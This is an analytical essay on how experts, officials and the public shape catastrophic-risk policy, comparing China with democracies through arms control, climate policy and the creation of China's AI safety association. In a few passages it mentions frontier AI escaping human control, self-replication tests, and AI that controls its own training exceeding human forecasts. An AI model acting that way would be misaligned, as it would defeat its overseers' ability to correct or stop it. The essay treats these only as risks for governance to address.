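# Persuading Experts, Officials or the Public: Routes to Catastrophic-Risk Policy in China and in Democracies

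## The three routes, the two kinds of political system, and how to tell whether persuasion worked

Catastrophic-risk policy is the set of laws, rules and institutions governments use to try to prevent disasters that could kill very large numbers of people or permanently damage whole societies. It includes pandemic preparedness, laboratory biosafety, nuclear arms control and climate policy. It also includes rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One feared outcome of frontier AI is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system. Air pollution is a borderline case because it kills steadily rather than all at once. But governments have acted on it often enough that there is a record of how they came to act, while there is very little such evidence for rarer disasters.

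Policies to prevent catastrophes are hard to get adopted, however good the science is. The harm is rare or has never happened. Firms, laboratories and ministries face immediate losses that they can estimate, while the benefit is a disaster that does not happen, which no politician can show to anyone. Most voters have never experienced the danger, so they do not ask for protection from it.

Governments also have limited attention, which Wang (2008), in *Changing Models of China's Policy Agenda Setting*, ranks above money, staff and time among the things they lack. Wang uses Chinese coal mining to show that attention follows danger only loosely. Deadly accidents were more frequent in the 1980s, when hardly anyone treated them as a public issue. Even as the death rate fell steadily from the mid-1990s, heavy newspaper and television coverage raised the salience of mine safety (the amount of attention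 the public pays to it) and made it a national concern.

Schwabe (2016), in *Disruptive Events of Environmental Pollution as a Transformative Force*, describes something similar in Beijing. The city's average air quality had not changed fundamentally in the years before 2013, most years brought one or two long spells of severe pollution, and the public had seemed rather indifferent. Schwabe treats the extreme smog of January 2013 as a focusing event, meaning a sudden disaster, scandal or demonstration that puts a risk on the political agenda. Advocates who warn of something that has never happened can't point to a past disaster, so they have to rely on forecasts, near misses and demonstrations.

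An advocate can reach the people able to adopt a policy by three persuasion routes. On the expert route, scientists and scholars advise decision-makers through committees, commissioned reports and briefings. On the elite route, the advocate tries to directly persuade the party leaders, ministers, legislators and senior officials who can adopt, block or enforce a policy. Often a policy entrepreneur, a person who invests time and reputation in one measure, does most of this work. Mass persuasion means changing what the public believes or demands so that decision-makers respond to it. In practice people mix the routes. For example, a virologist who briefs both a minister and a newspaper uses at least two.

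Whatever the route, a proposal has to pass three stages: access, when someone with power hears it; adoption, when it becomes a rule; and enforcement, when officials apply the rule. It is easy to mistake one stage for the next, as when a rule is adopted but not enforced. From the early 1990s, deputies from China's poorer inland provinces complained every year at the national legislature that economic policy favoured the coast. In 1996 the legislature passed a five-year plan that promised more balanced development. By Wang's account, officials then made little real effort to carry it out, and the central government did not launch a programme for the western provinces until 1999.

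### Who decides

China is a party-state, in which Communist Party bodies direct the ministries, the courts and the legislature. The top body is the Politburo, a group of about two dozen senior party leaders headed by the general secretary, Xi Jinping. It includes a smaller Standing Committee. The State Council, the cabinet under the premier, runs the ministries and issues regulations. Xi has also built up party commissions above the ministries. Perry (2024), in *China's Governance in the "New Era" of Xi Jinping*, explains that these grew out of older "leading small groups" and that Xi chairs many of them himself and uses them to overcome disputes between agencies and territories. The Fletcher Forum's *The Personalist Republic of China* lists the premier and the State Council among the counterweights he has sidelined.

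Provinces, cities and counties carry out most of what Beijing decides. The National People's Congress, the legislature, passes laws and gives deputies a place to complain, but it rarely blocks what the party leadership has decided. Even a fairly technical document can involve many party and state bodies. Nine of them, led by the internet regulator, signed the 2021 guidance on online algorithms, one of the documents listed in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023).

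In the United States, a bill needs the approval of both houses of Congress and the president's signature, and in the Senate it usually needs 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Courts can strike down statutes and agency rules, and the states legislate for themselves. Each of these is a veto point, a person or body whose refusal is enough to stop a policy. The United Kingdom has far fewer. A government with a secure majority in the House of Commons can pass nearly any statute, the House of Lords can mostly only delay bills, and judges can quash a minister's decision but cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. In the European Union, the Commission drafts laws, the Parliament and the Council of member governments must both agree to them, and national authorities do much of the enforcement, some more actively than others.

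So democracies differ in how easily a persuaded leader can get a law passed. In this respect, a British prime minister with a large majority is in some ways closer to a Chinese leader than to an American president who faces a hostile Senate. Unlike the Chinese leader, though, the prime minister still answers to an opposition, a free press, judges and the next election.

### The domestic-structure argument

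*Ideas do not float freely* (Risse-Kappen, 1994) is the best-known attempt to explain how a political system affects persuasion. It traces how "common security", the idea that in a nuclear standoff neither side can be safe unless the other feels safe too, spread late in the Cold War. A loose network of Western arms-control scientists, peace researchers and Social Democratic politicians promoted the idea from the late 1970s. The Palme commission, an international panel that included a senior Soviet academic, published a report under that title in 1982. The Soviet leadership adopted the idea in less than four years and West Germany in about ten, but in the United States it never became more than a minority view. Risse-Kappen explains these differences in six steps.

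1. Pressure does not choose a policy. A crisis gives leaders a reason to change something and leaves several responses open.
2. Leaders hear many competing ideas. The promoters of any one of them need a channel into the political system, and then allies inside it who can put together a winning coalition.
3. A country's domestic structure (its political institutions, the ties between state and society, and the values of its political culture) fixes how many channels exist and how large the coalition has to be.
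4. A centralised state has few channels, and they lead to the top. Getting in is hard. But a leader who is persuaded needs few other people's consent, so policy can change fast.
5. An open, decentralised state offers a hearing to almost anyone. Its many veto points demand a broad coalition, though, and because coalitions keep shifting, a victory may not last.
6. The idea must also fit what the people who decide already believe. In a centralised state that means the leader's outlook, in an open one a much wider set of attitudes.

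Risse-Kappen supports the claim that pressure leaves choices open by pointing to Mikhail Gorbachev's predecessors. Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko faced much the same failing economy and American military build-up, but they walked out of arms talks in 1983 and produced more weapons. Gorbachev could also have returned to the limited détente of the 1970s, or reformed the economy while keeping the system of repression, as China's leaders did under roughly similar conditions.

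The Soviet case also illustrates the narrow channel. Georgii Arbatov, who ran the Moscow institute that studied the United States and Canada, sat on the Palme commission and later belonged to Gorbachev's inner circle of foreign-policy advisers. Contacts like his had almost no effect on Soviet policy until Gorbachev, who was willing to listen, took office in 1985. The same people and ideas then became very influential. In February 1986 Gorbachev told a party congress that security between the superpowers could only be mutual, and in December 1988 he announced large unilateral troop cuts.

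American campaigners had the opposite experience. In 1986 and 1987 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, worked with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the two countries' main nuclear test sites. The stations showed that outsiders could verify a ban on testing, which removed one of the US government's main objections to it. The campaigners quickly gained access to Congress, and in the autumn of 1986 the House of Representatives voted for a one-year moratorium. The Reagan administration, congressional Republicans and some leading Democrats, including Senator Sam Nunn, then defeated it. But in the same years arms controllers managed to protect the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, this time with support from Nunn and the European allies.

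West Germany fitted neither pattern. Its parties, churches and unions were well organised, and its governments were usually coalitions. Outsiders had fewer ways to influence policy than in Washington, and the process took longer, but ideas that won over the main organisations tended to keep their support. By the mid-1980s common security had support from the centre-left to the centre-right, including from the conservative chancellor, Helmut Kohl, who used its substance under a different name.

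Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell, tested the argument on a harder case. His chapter *Transnational relations, domestic structures, and security policy in the USSR and Russia* (1995) notes that earlier theorists would have considered a secretive, centralised dictatorship one of the least likely places for outside influence, and military policy the least likely subject. The theory would therefore gain strong support if scientists could get a hearing there. His companion article, *The paradox of state strength* (1995), compares the country at different times. After 1989, as the Soviet system opened up, disarmament advocates were freer to promote their policies but less able to get anyone to implement them.

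Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) then extended the history back to the 1950s, using Russian archives and interviews. According to Abrams's review (2001), the book covers how Nikita Khrushchev came to agree to the ban on atmospheric tests, the missile-defence treaty of 1972 and Gorbachev's unilateral halt to testing in July 1985, and weighs the scientists' part in each against other explanations. Evangelista concludes that outside networks were at times crucial, mainly in nudging Soviet policy towards moderate responses, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society.

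Comparing one country before and after a change is better evidence than comparing the Soviet Union with the United States, which differ in many ways. It is still not an experiment, because after 1989 the Soviet economy collapsed and then the state did too. Either collapse would have made policies harder to implement, whatever happened to the number of channels. The argument is probably right about the direction of the effect, but the comparison doesn't measure its size.

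When policy depends on one leader's willingness to listen, advocates can do little to create that willingness, and they may lose all they have gained when the leader changes. Quick decisions are also not always good ones. In 1988 China's Politburo decided on rapid price liberalisation in a series of internal meetings and made no effort to win public support. When the plan was announced that August, people rushed to buy goods and withdraw their savings, and consumer prices rose 18.8 per cent that year.

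### Where the argument fits badly

For decades, most Western specialists would have denied that China was centralised in the sense the theory needs. They usually called its system "fragmented authoritarianism". As Perry describes it, ministries, commissions and local governments with conflicting interests bargained over nearly everything. The resulting policies were compromises, which sectors and regions then applied differently. Local officials could stall a directive or hide information from their superiors. This fragmentation also let journalists, lawyers and campaign groups act as policy entrepreneurs. If China works this way, there are more routes to influencing policy than the theory predicts, but persuading a leader achieves less.

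Analysts disagree about how far this still holds under Xi. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Embedded Authoritarianism in the Xi Jinping Era* argues that he has fundamentally transformed the old bargaining order. JFIR's *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (2021), from a Japanese foreign-policy institute, reports that some scholars think the older model only has limits, while others want to replace it. Perry suggests the term "fused authoritarianism" for Xi's goal of a disciplined party loyal to one leader, but leaves open how much of it he has achieved. One of the biographers she reviews finds that lower levels still evade central policies and that Xi often complains about it. The Diplomat's *The Power* (2023) also says that even Xi cannot fully implement his preferences.

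These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different stages. Xi has clearly centralised adoption, but enforcement remains patchy, as it was before him. Access may well have become worse. Two other scholars whom Perry reviews describe an echo chamber in which officials make a show of agreeing where they once argued and experimented. Proposals have also become harder to time. *Burying Deng* (Czin 2025) recounts how Xi disrupted the political calendar by delaying the Third Plenum, a major party meeting, until well into 2024, which is awkward for anyone who had a proposal ready for it.

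Democracies also make some policy in secret. In 1947 a small committee of British ministers decided to build an atomic bomb without most of the cabinet knowing. Democracies still handle intelligence, weapons and other classified matters somewhat like this, and they are starting to handle parts of AI policy this way too. Experts' access also depends on who holds office. When Ronald Reagan brought hard-liners into government in 1981, American arms-control experts lost their influence over policy. It took a mass peace movement and pressure from European allies to restore it, mainly through Congress.

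Another weakness is that domestic structure cannot explain why some campaigns win and others lose in the same country at the same time. Human rights groups changed American policy under Presidents Carter and Reagan more than environmental groups did, although both faced the same Congress and courts. The content of the idea must account for part of this difference, so the sixth step, on fit with existing beliefs, matters. It is also the easiest step to misuse, because an analyst who sees that an idea succeeded can simply conclude that it "fitted", which does not explain the success.

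### Six ways an issue reaches the agenda in China

Wang's article classifies Chinese agenda-setting by who raises an issue and how much the public takes part. This is more precise than calling the system "centralised" or "fragmented".

| | Leaders start it | Advisers start it | Citizens start it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Little public participation** | Closed door | Inside access | Outside access |
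| **Much public participation** | Mobilization | Reach-out | Popular pressure |

Wang's example of the closed-door model is the 1988 price reform. In the mobilization model, leaders also decide first, but they need the public's cooperation and so campaign for it. Leaders issue instructions, the propaganda apparatus spreads them, people study them in groups, officials publicise model cases, and a consensus is supposed to follow. Mao Zedong set most of his major agendas this way, and his successors did the same with the one-child policy in 1980.

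Inside access is the purest form of the expert route. On 23 August 1950, when North Korea held most of the peninsula, a staff officer named Lei Yingfu and his colleagues concluded that American troops would probably land at Inchon, most likely on 15 September, a day of high tide. Mao wrote on their report that the judgement was sound and important, and began to deploy forces. The Americans landed there on that day. After 1978, think tanks gradually took over this role from gifted individuals. Between December 2002 and April 2007, the Politburo held forty-one study sessions with invited scholars, about one every forty days.

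Advisers who meet resistance inside the government sometimes turn to the public, a route Wang calls reach-out. In 2005 a group at a State Council research centre, working with the World Health Organization, judged China's market-based health reforms unsuccessful. Hardly anyone noticed while the reports were only in an internal journal. Then Ge Yanfeng, an official at the centre, gave the conclusion to the press. A public controversy followed, and the government later promised wider health coverage. Wang thinks advisers seldom try this, because it risks offending the people they advise.

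With outside access, citizens write to the leaders. The writers are usually prominent, but even their letters mostly go unread. Environmental groups did get Premier Wen Jiabao to suspend plans for dams on the Nu River in 2004, but they had used the press as well as letters. In 2005, sixty-one organisations wrote again because they feared the project would restart. Popular pressure combines letters with mobilised public opinion. Guangzhou newspapers ran at least six critical stories about the city's detention of migrants in 2000 and 2001, to little effect. In 2003, a young man named Sun Zhigang was fatally beaten in a detention centre there. The news spread through an online forum and then the national press, and within months the State Council had abolished the detention system.

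The grid's columns are leaders, advisers and citizens, which match the three persuasion routes fairly well, but the grid has limits. Wang wrote under Xi's predecessor, expected letters and public pressure to grow in importance, and was arguing that China's politics had opened up more than Western critics acknowledged. The grid also covers only how issues reach the agenda, not adoption or enforcement. *The Framework of Crisis-Induced Agenda Setting in China* (Liu and Chan 2018) proposes five patterns for how the government handles public demands in a crisis, one of which is a merely symbolic agenda. A single rule can also belong in several boxes. Sheehan traces China's 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms to party leaders' alarm, in 2017, at news apps that chose what people read. Public anger over the treatment of food-delivery workers later added worker protections to a text whose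 main purpose was to control information.

### Four tests for a claim of influence

Famous successes are a poor guide to which route works, because failures get less attention. Scholars have written many studies of single campaigns that won and far fewer of campaigns that lost. Scientists who briefed a leader shortly before a change of policy are also more likely to talk about it than those who briefed a leader who did nothing. If a hundred groups send private reports to Beijing and the leadership acts on one, a reader who hears only of that one will conclude that private reports work. Leaders also sometimes credit advisers for their own purposes, which makes the advisers' influence harder to judge. Gorbachev told Willy Brandt, the former West German chancellor, that his thinking drew on the Palme commission, but Risse-Kappen concedes that Gorbachev may have said so to make views he already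 held seem more respectable. Four tests help to identify the cases in which persuasion did change policy.

The simplest test is timing. The persuasion must have come before the decision, and before the decision-maker reached the same view independently. China's environment ministry began publishing hourly readings of fine particles for 74 cities at the start of 2013, just as the great smog settled on Beijing. The smog cannot have caused the decision to publish, because the government had announced the plan in 2012.

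Timing matters most for claims about public opinion, because opinion often follows leaders. A survey taken at the end of a Chinese mobilization campaign would find close agreement between the public and the policy, but the campaign would have produced it. Voters in democracies also take cues from the parties they support. In Germany, the Social Democrats adopted common security in 1979, so the wide support in polls by 1982 and 1983 may partly reflect their lead. But Kohl's Christian Democrats took up the language of common security only after those polls, which looks much more like politicians following voters. Whose opinion moves policy in the United States is a separate question that researchers dispute.

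The next test is whether there is a documented path, meaning a named person, a report or a meeting, and a trace of it in the decision. Lei Yingfu's Inchon paper clearly meets this test because Mao's comments on it survive. Arbatov's path is fairly well documented, since he sat on the Palme commission and was later close to Gorbachev, but one has to assume that he passed the idea on. Popular pressure is the hardest route to document. Wang admits that researchers can at best conjecture about its influence from the order of events, except when a sudden focusing event makes the link easier to see. Mass persuasion may therefore have had more effect than anyone can prove, and its supporters can also exaggerate that effect.

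A claim of influence must then hold up against rival explanations. Many Americans believe that Reagan's military spending forced Gorbachev to change course. Risse-Kappen replies that the same spending had made Gorbachev's predecessors more hostile, and that some Soviet reformers said it had made their work harder. This is a good reply to the claim that the build-up was sufficient, but it does not show that Gorbachev would have acted without economic decline, nor does Risse-Kappen claim it does. He attributes the demand for new ideas to the decline, and the choice of ideas to the network. Most honest claims of influence are similar, in that the adviser rarely causes the change of course and more often supplies its content.

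Finally, someone must have enforced the rule. The House of Representatives' vote for a test moratorium was a partial win and showed that advocates had real access, but the United States went on testing. Centralised states also fail at this stage, though in a different way. After years of sending reform directives down from above, Eduard Shevardnadze, Gorbachev's foreign minister, concluded that people carry them out only if they share the centre's interests or fear it. A rule on AI or dangerous pathogens exists only on paper unless there is some evidence of enforcement, such as a responsible agency, funded inspectors, or a laboratory or company that had to change what it was doing.

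## Reaching China's leaders through expert advisers

Scientists rarely get to warn China's leaders about a large danger in person. They usually work upward through posts, committees and reports, though some skip a step or take the steps in a different order. Very few ever lecture to the Politburo. Each step requires something different of the expert, and outsiders can see much more of some steps than of others.

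### How a warning travels upward

Experts who come to advise China's leaders usually start with a post at a leading university or in the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state body that runs many of the country's research institutes. Policy ideas in China often spread mainly through academics, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. University presidents are generally party officials, so an expert needs a research programme that fits national goals as well as a scientific reputation. Outsiders can easily see who holds these posts and whom the leadership honours. In 2024 Xi Jinping wrote a public letter of praise to Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing and China's only winner of the Turing Award, the top prize in computing.

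A ministry may then put the expert on an advisory committee. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who also advises the State Council, chaired one for the Ministry of Science and Technology. Committee members have to word their concerns in a way the ministry is willing to publish beside its plans for growth. It is hard to tell who argued for a given line because the members' discussions are not public, though the membership and final text often are.

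Experts can also write an internal reference report, or *neican*, which has restricted circulation among officials and leaders. Universities, academies and the state news agency all produce them. The author has to be brief, explain why the matter is urgent for China, and propose something an official could do. If a leader writes an instruction on the report, as Mao did on the paper that predicted the Inchon landing, the ministries below have to respond. Both the reports and the leaders' comments are secret, so outsiders see almost none of this and can't say how many reports have warned about AI or what happened to them. Some universities also count a leader's comment as an academic achievement, which gives authors one more reason to publicise only their successes.

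A commissioned assessment is much easier to follow. The government asks a large group of researchers to review the evidence on a question, several agencies take part, and the result is often published. The experts have less freedom because any of the agencies may object to a finding, but agencies that have endorsed a finding can't easily dismiss it later.

Politburo study sessions are the most visible step. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese policy and technology, describes them as regular two-hour meetings, each on a topic that the general secretary considers a priority. Experts therefore cannot request a session, and depend on the leadership to think of them when it picks the subject. *CCP Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2021) counts 144 sessions by October 2020, on subjects including banking, philosophy and climate change.

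Lectures to China's leaders do more than inform them. The scholar Yiyi Lu, quoted in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), pointed out that the sessions also send signals to lower officials, forge agreement among the leaders and improve the leaders' image. A lecture may thus come after the leadership has already decided, so an invitation to speak is not proof that the lecturer changed the leaders' minds. The public usually learns the date, the lecturer's name and what the general secretary said, but hardly anything about the lecture itself. An exception is a talk on AI that Tan Tieniu, a computer-vision researcher and senior official of the academy, gave to the legislature's Standing Committee, translated in Tan, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*. Tan began by crediting Xi with putting innovation at the centre of national development. Experts who speak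 at this level are expected to start from the leader's priorities and then fit in their own concerns.

The last step is to get an adviser's idea into the wording of a party document, such as a five-year plan or the decision of a Central Committee plenum. Lower officials read these texts to learn what they may propose, fund or forbid. By this point, the expert mainly contributes a phrase that drafters can use without offending any body that must approve the text. Outsiders can find out when the phrase appeared and compare it with earlier documents, but party documents do not name the advisers behind it.

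### The 2006 climate assessment

The best-known claim that expert advisers changed Chinese policy on a global risk concerns climate change. In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) argues that in the late 2000s Chinese leaders really came to believe in the danger ("climate-pilled" is slang for convinced).

China helped to found the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, but for years it resisted binding commitments. The government's main worry was getting enough energy. In the 1980s and 1990s, peak demand for electricity often exceeded supply by 10 to 20 per cent, and parts of the country had rolling blackouts. Chinese negotiators argued that the industrialised countries had caused most of the problem and should bear more of the cost. Some commentators went further and alleged a "low-carbon conspiracy" by the West to slow China's development. Some influential people held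 this view, but it was never mainstream.

Meanwhile the government had commissioned a four-year study by twelve agencies of how climate change would affect China. The resulting *National Assessment Report on Climate Change*, published in 2006, found that warming already threatened the country's ecosystems and food supply, partly by worsening droughts. In 2011 the 12th Five-Year Plan made clean technology a core part of economic policy and set a target for carbon emissions per unit of output. Talk of a conspiracy stopped after that, though Chan leaves open whether censors helped stop it. In September 2020 Xi told the United Nations that China would aim for carbon neutrality before 2060.

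The timing only loosely fits Chan's account. China had passed a renewable energy law in 2005, and in March 2006 it adopted a target to cut energy use per unit of output by 20 per cent within five years. Both came before the assessment appeared at the end of 2006, although the ministries may have seen drafts. China's public position also didn't change at once. In 2007 President Hu Jintao was still telling other governments that the first priority of developing countries was economic growth.

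This path from expert advice to policy is better documented than most. The report exists, the agencies that took part are on record, and some of them later had to carry out the policy. But the record can't show whether Politburo members read the findings and changed their minds because of them. The report's link to the 2020 pledge is weaker, because the pledge came fourteen years later under a different leader. A more likely source for the pledge is later modelling of low-carbon pathways by a group at Tsinghua under Xie Zhenhua, for many years China's chief climate negotiator. The group published this work a few weeks after Xi's speech.

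Several other motives could have produced the same policies. China is the world's largest importer of oil and gas, and Chan accepts that energy security was a big reason for the turn to clean energy. But he argues that a government that cared only about imports would not try so hard to move away from coal, which China has in abundance, or to cut emissions from steel, aluminium and cement. This is a good reply to the energy security explanation alone, but a weaker one to all the other explanations combined. Burning less coal also clears the air over Chinese cities, which was urgent after the smog of 2013. Solar panels and batteries brought exports and jobs. Diplomacy may explain the timing of Xi's 2020 pledge, because European leaders had pressed him for a neutrality target at a summit earlier that month.

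Even so, the rival explanations are incomplete. Smog cannot account for a plan adopted in 2011, and neither clean air nor energy security requires a carbon target, let alone net-zero emissions. A leader trying to please Europe can easily make a promise that falls due in 2060, but the 2011 carbon target applied within five years, and provincial officials had to meet their share of it.

China's record on enforcement is mixed. It makes and installs most of the world's clean-energy equipment, but it has also kept building coal-fired power stations.

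Chan's claim therefore seems right in a modest form. The assessment probably helped officials see climate change as a threat to China, and it gave scientific backing to measures that several ministries wanted for other reasons. It is much harder to show that the assessment would have changed policy without those ministries. This success may be harder to repeat with AI, because clean technology created a large industry that gained from climate policy, whereas safety tests on AI mostly impose costs on developers, at least in the short run.

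Chan concludes that Chinese policymakers have to see AI safety as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. The suspicion he describes has already returned. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing has dismissed some calls to slow AI as "fearmongering" meant to hold China back.

### How four insiders built an AI safety institute

Four people did the most to bring the warning about AI to China's leaders. Yao has been the bluntest. At a government-backed conference in Shanghai in 2024, he said that humanity was creating a far more powerful species and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan had experience drafting policy. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now runs a security studies centre at Tsinghua, led work on a set of AI principles as early as 2019. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences,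 sits on a national committee on AI governance and has briefed the UN Security Council on the risk of extinction.

They had an early success with wording in 2021, when the committee that Xue chaired published ethical norms for AI that included a call to keep it always under human control. Few officials elsewhere in the government took up the idea. Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, interviewed Matt Sheehan, whose history of the algorithm rules appeared earlier. Sheehan recalled that before ChatGPT the science ministry was the only part of the government that referred to such dangers. The binding rules of those years dealt mainly with what people could see and say online.

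Events abroad then made the subject more respectable. In May 2023 Zeng and other Chinese academics and business leaders signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That November the British government held a summit on frontier AI at Bletchley Park and invited China, despite objections at home. China signed the closing declaration, which referred to possible "catastrophic" harm. Britain and the United States also announced there that they would set up government institutes to test advanced models. According to Singer and colleagues, these announcements gave the Chinese experts something specific to ask for.

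In July 2024 they got stronger wording, from a much higher body. The decision of the party's Third Plenum, which set economic and social goals for the next five years, called for "an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and in AI policy it had mostly referred to political stability and control of content. But here the phrase appeared in a passage on public safety, alongside subjects such as pandemics and cybersecurity. Sheehan told Colville that this was the first direct reference to AI safety in that sense at so high a level.

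The party's later explanations raised different concerns, though. The official commentary mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official from Jiangsu province called in the *People's Daily* for research on "frontier safety technology". The plenum had given experts a phrase they could build on, without specifying which risks it covered.

For months afterwards, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become China's counterpart to the British and American institutes, and some put up websites claiming the role. In February 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. The coalition of existing institutions includes Tsinghua, Peking University, two state-backed AI laboratories and two research bodies under the industry ministry. This spared the government from picking one winner.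 The association's Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", the reverse of the English order.

Singer and colleagues see the association as a real victory for people who had warned about catastrophic risk for years. They also found that its main job was to represent China abroad. It had no visible staff, research teams or budget of its own, while Britain's institute began with about £50 million a year and came to employ more than a hundred people. The association also didn't appear to be set up to test Chinese models. Some of its members ran tests, but their quality was sometimes unclear. Singer and colleagues think the government probably backed the association mostly to gain a part in global discussions. That motive explains both the launch in Paris and the association's lack of power at home, which makes it more convincing than a sudden conversion to safety.

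Two months after the launch, the Politburo held its second study session on AI. According to the official report, Xi warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues say only that this may show the influence of the people around CnAISDA. Neither of the experts who lectured to the Politburo on AI was one of the four. Gao Wen of Peking University gave the lecture in 2018. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave it in 2025, according to the translation by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

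Zheng's remarks to the Politburo are not public. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, he first spoke in public about the dangers of frontier AI that July. He warned that once AI controls its own training it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He may have told the leaders the same in April, or he may have felt free to say it in July because Xi had already spoken of unprecedented risks. DigiChina's *Forum* on the April session notes that the fullest public account of each AI session is a report by Xinhua, the state news agency. These reports are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

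### What CnAISDA has done since its launch

The association became more visible in July 2025, when it organised the first plenary session on safety at the World AI Conference, China's main annual AI event. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful planning ministry, said there that several institutions had set up the association "with the support of the government". No official had publicly confirmed this before.

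At the same session, the association released a new version of the safety promises that seventeen Chinese companies had made in December 2024. The companies now promised to prevent risks "in frontier fields", but the text did not define these risks. Concordia AI counted five new signatories and found the published examples of how firms were keeping the promises rather generic. In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a follow-up published by AI Frontiers, Singer and his co-authors noted that DeepSeek, probably China's best-known developer at the time, was missing from the second round. They concluded that China had so far built a platform for engagement, not the supervision system the Third Plenum had promised.

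Little had changed a year later. On 18 July 2026 CnAISDA held a closed-door dialogue for more than seventy Chinese and foreign participants, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Yao named misuse, long-horizon loss of control and "cognitive erosion" as the main risks and presented his team's work on automated testing. The association promised more evaluation research, standards work and international exchange, but announced no power to inspect laboratories or delay models.

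Its members have done more than the association itself. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the two state-backed laboratories, worked with Concordia AI on a framework for managing severe risks, and the accompanying report covered tests of eighteen leading models for dangerous capabilities such as self-replication and help with biological weapons. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, also runs safety assessments. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how it invited companies to register for them in 2026, which is much weaker than requiring them to take part.

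### Reading what Chinese experts say in public

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research group that warns of extinction from AI, collects statements by Xi, Yao, Zeng, Xue and others as evidence that China wants to coordinate. The quotations are real, but a collection of encouraging ones can't show how common such statements are or whether anyone acted on them. The memo also doesn't separate the question of whether an expert has influence from whether they sincerely fear AI or are saying whatever is useful.

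*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* gives the most careful account of whether experts in China mean what they say. They generally avoid contradicting party guidelines, and a prominent expert may repeat a message when told to. But they have a lot of room to say what they think until the leadership has settled its view. Some may take up AI safety to look like far-sighted members of a global elite, which is more likely when their interest is recent and shallow. The essay rejects the idea that their statements about AI risk are mainly a show for foreigners, because most of those it examines were in Chinese, many in speeches to audiences in China, and nobody promoted them abroad.

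An expert's record is therefore a better guide than any single quotation. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote about machines that might surpass the human brain in 2015, long before the subject was popular. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. His concern looks genuine, but he later said the answer was to build stronger defences rather than slow down, and his academy has produced little safety research. Zhou Bowen came to the subject later, yet the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which he directs, does some of China's best safety research. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua has warned for years that neural networks are hard to control. He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, which gives him a reason to stress the problem.

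By these standards Yao and Zeng almost certainly believe what they say. They have repeated it for years, at home and abroad, in terms much stronger than official policy required. Their influence is harder to establish. Sheehan considers Yao one of the computer scientists the government listens to most, but told Colville that outsiders "have to infer" whether his warnings reach the top leaders.

Specialists who attended the July 2026 conference in Shanghai still disagreed about China's progress on AI safety. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin writes that regulators remained focused on information control, that developers treated safety as a matter of compliance, and that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to make much progress. He expects more from proposals to stop criminals and terrorists from using AI in cyber, biological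 or chemical attacks. In the same collection, Paul Triolo sees a major change since 2025. He describes Xi's conference remarks on safety as groundbreaking and points to a growing network of capable testing bodies. But he finds little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand access to a company's model before release, or that its results affect whether a regulator approves the model.

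Triolo and Graylin are partly describing different stages. Triolo's evidence is strongest on access, since China's leader now uses some of the experts' language. Graylin looks at what regulators and companies do, which the experts have influenced much less.

Even Xi's words are ambiguous. He called for measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, identifies this as his first known reference to that risk for AI specifically. She does not think it yet shows that the leadership shares Western researchers' worry that a system might pursue its own goals, because the party also uses "control" to mean political control, cybersecurity and reliance on domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group offers a rival explanation for the shift, that Beijing has more to gain from looking responsible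 to foreign customers and governments now that Chinese models have nearly caught up with American ones. Both could be right, and nothing on the public record separates the effects of these motives from the effect of Yao's warnings.

### How the expert route fails

Governments can use experts mainly for diplomacy. Well-known scientists can reassure foreign audiences and win China a seat at meetings while policy at home stays the same. The sign of this is a gap between what an organisation does abroad and what it is allowed to do in China. In its first year, CnAISDA had an English website but no Chinese one, and it made its debut in Paris. Joint declarations deserve the same caution. In April 2026, sixteen Chinese scientific associations issued a call for global AI governance. According to Jiang (2026), in *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework*, the call was meant to help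 build an international academic consensus. To judge whether one of these organisations matters, a foreign government could ask which Chinese company has had to give it a model to test.

This use of experts brought Yao and his colleagues official recognition, which they may be able to use at home. But they risk spending their time on receptions and joint statements, and the government may drop them when relations with the West get worse.

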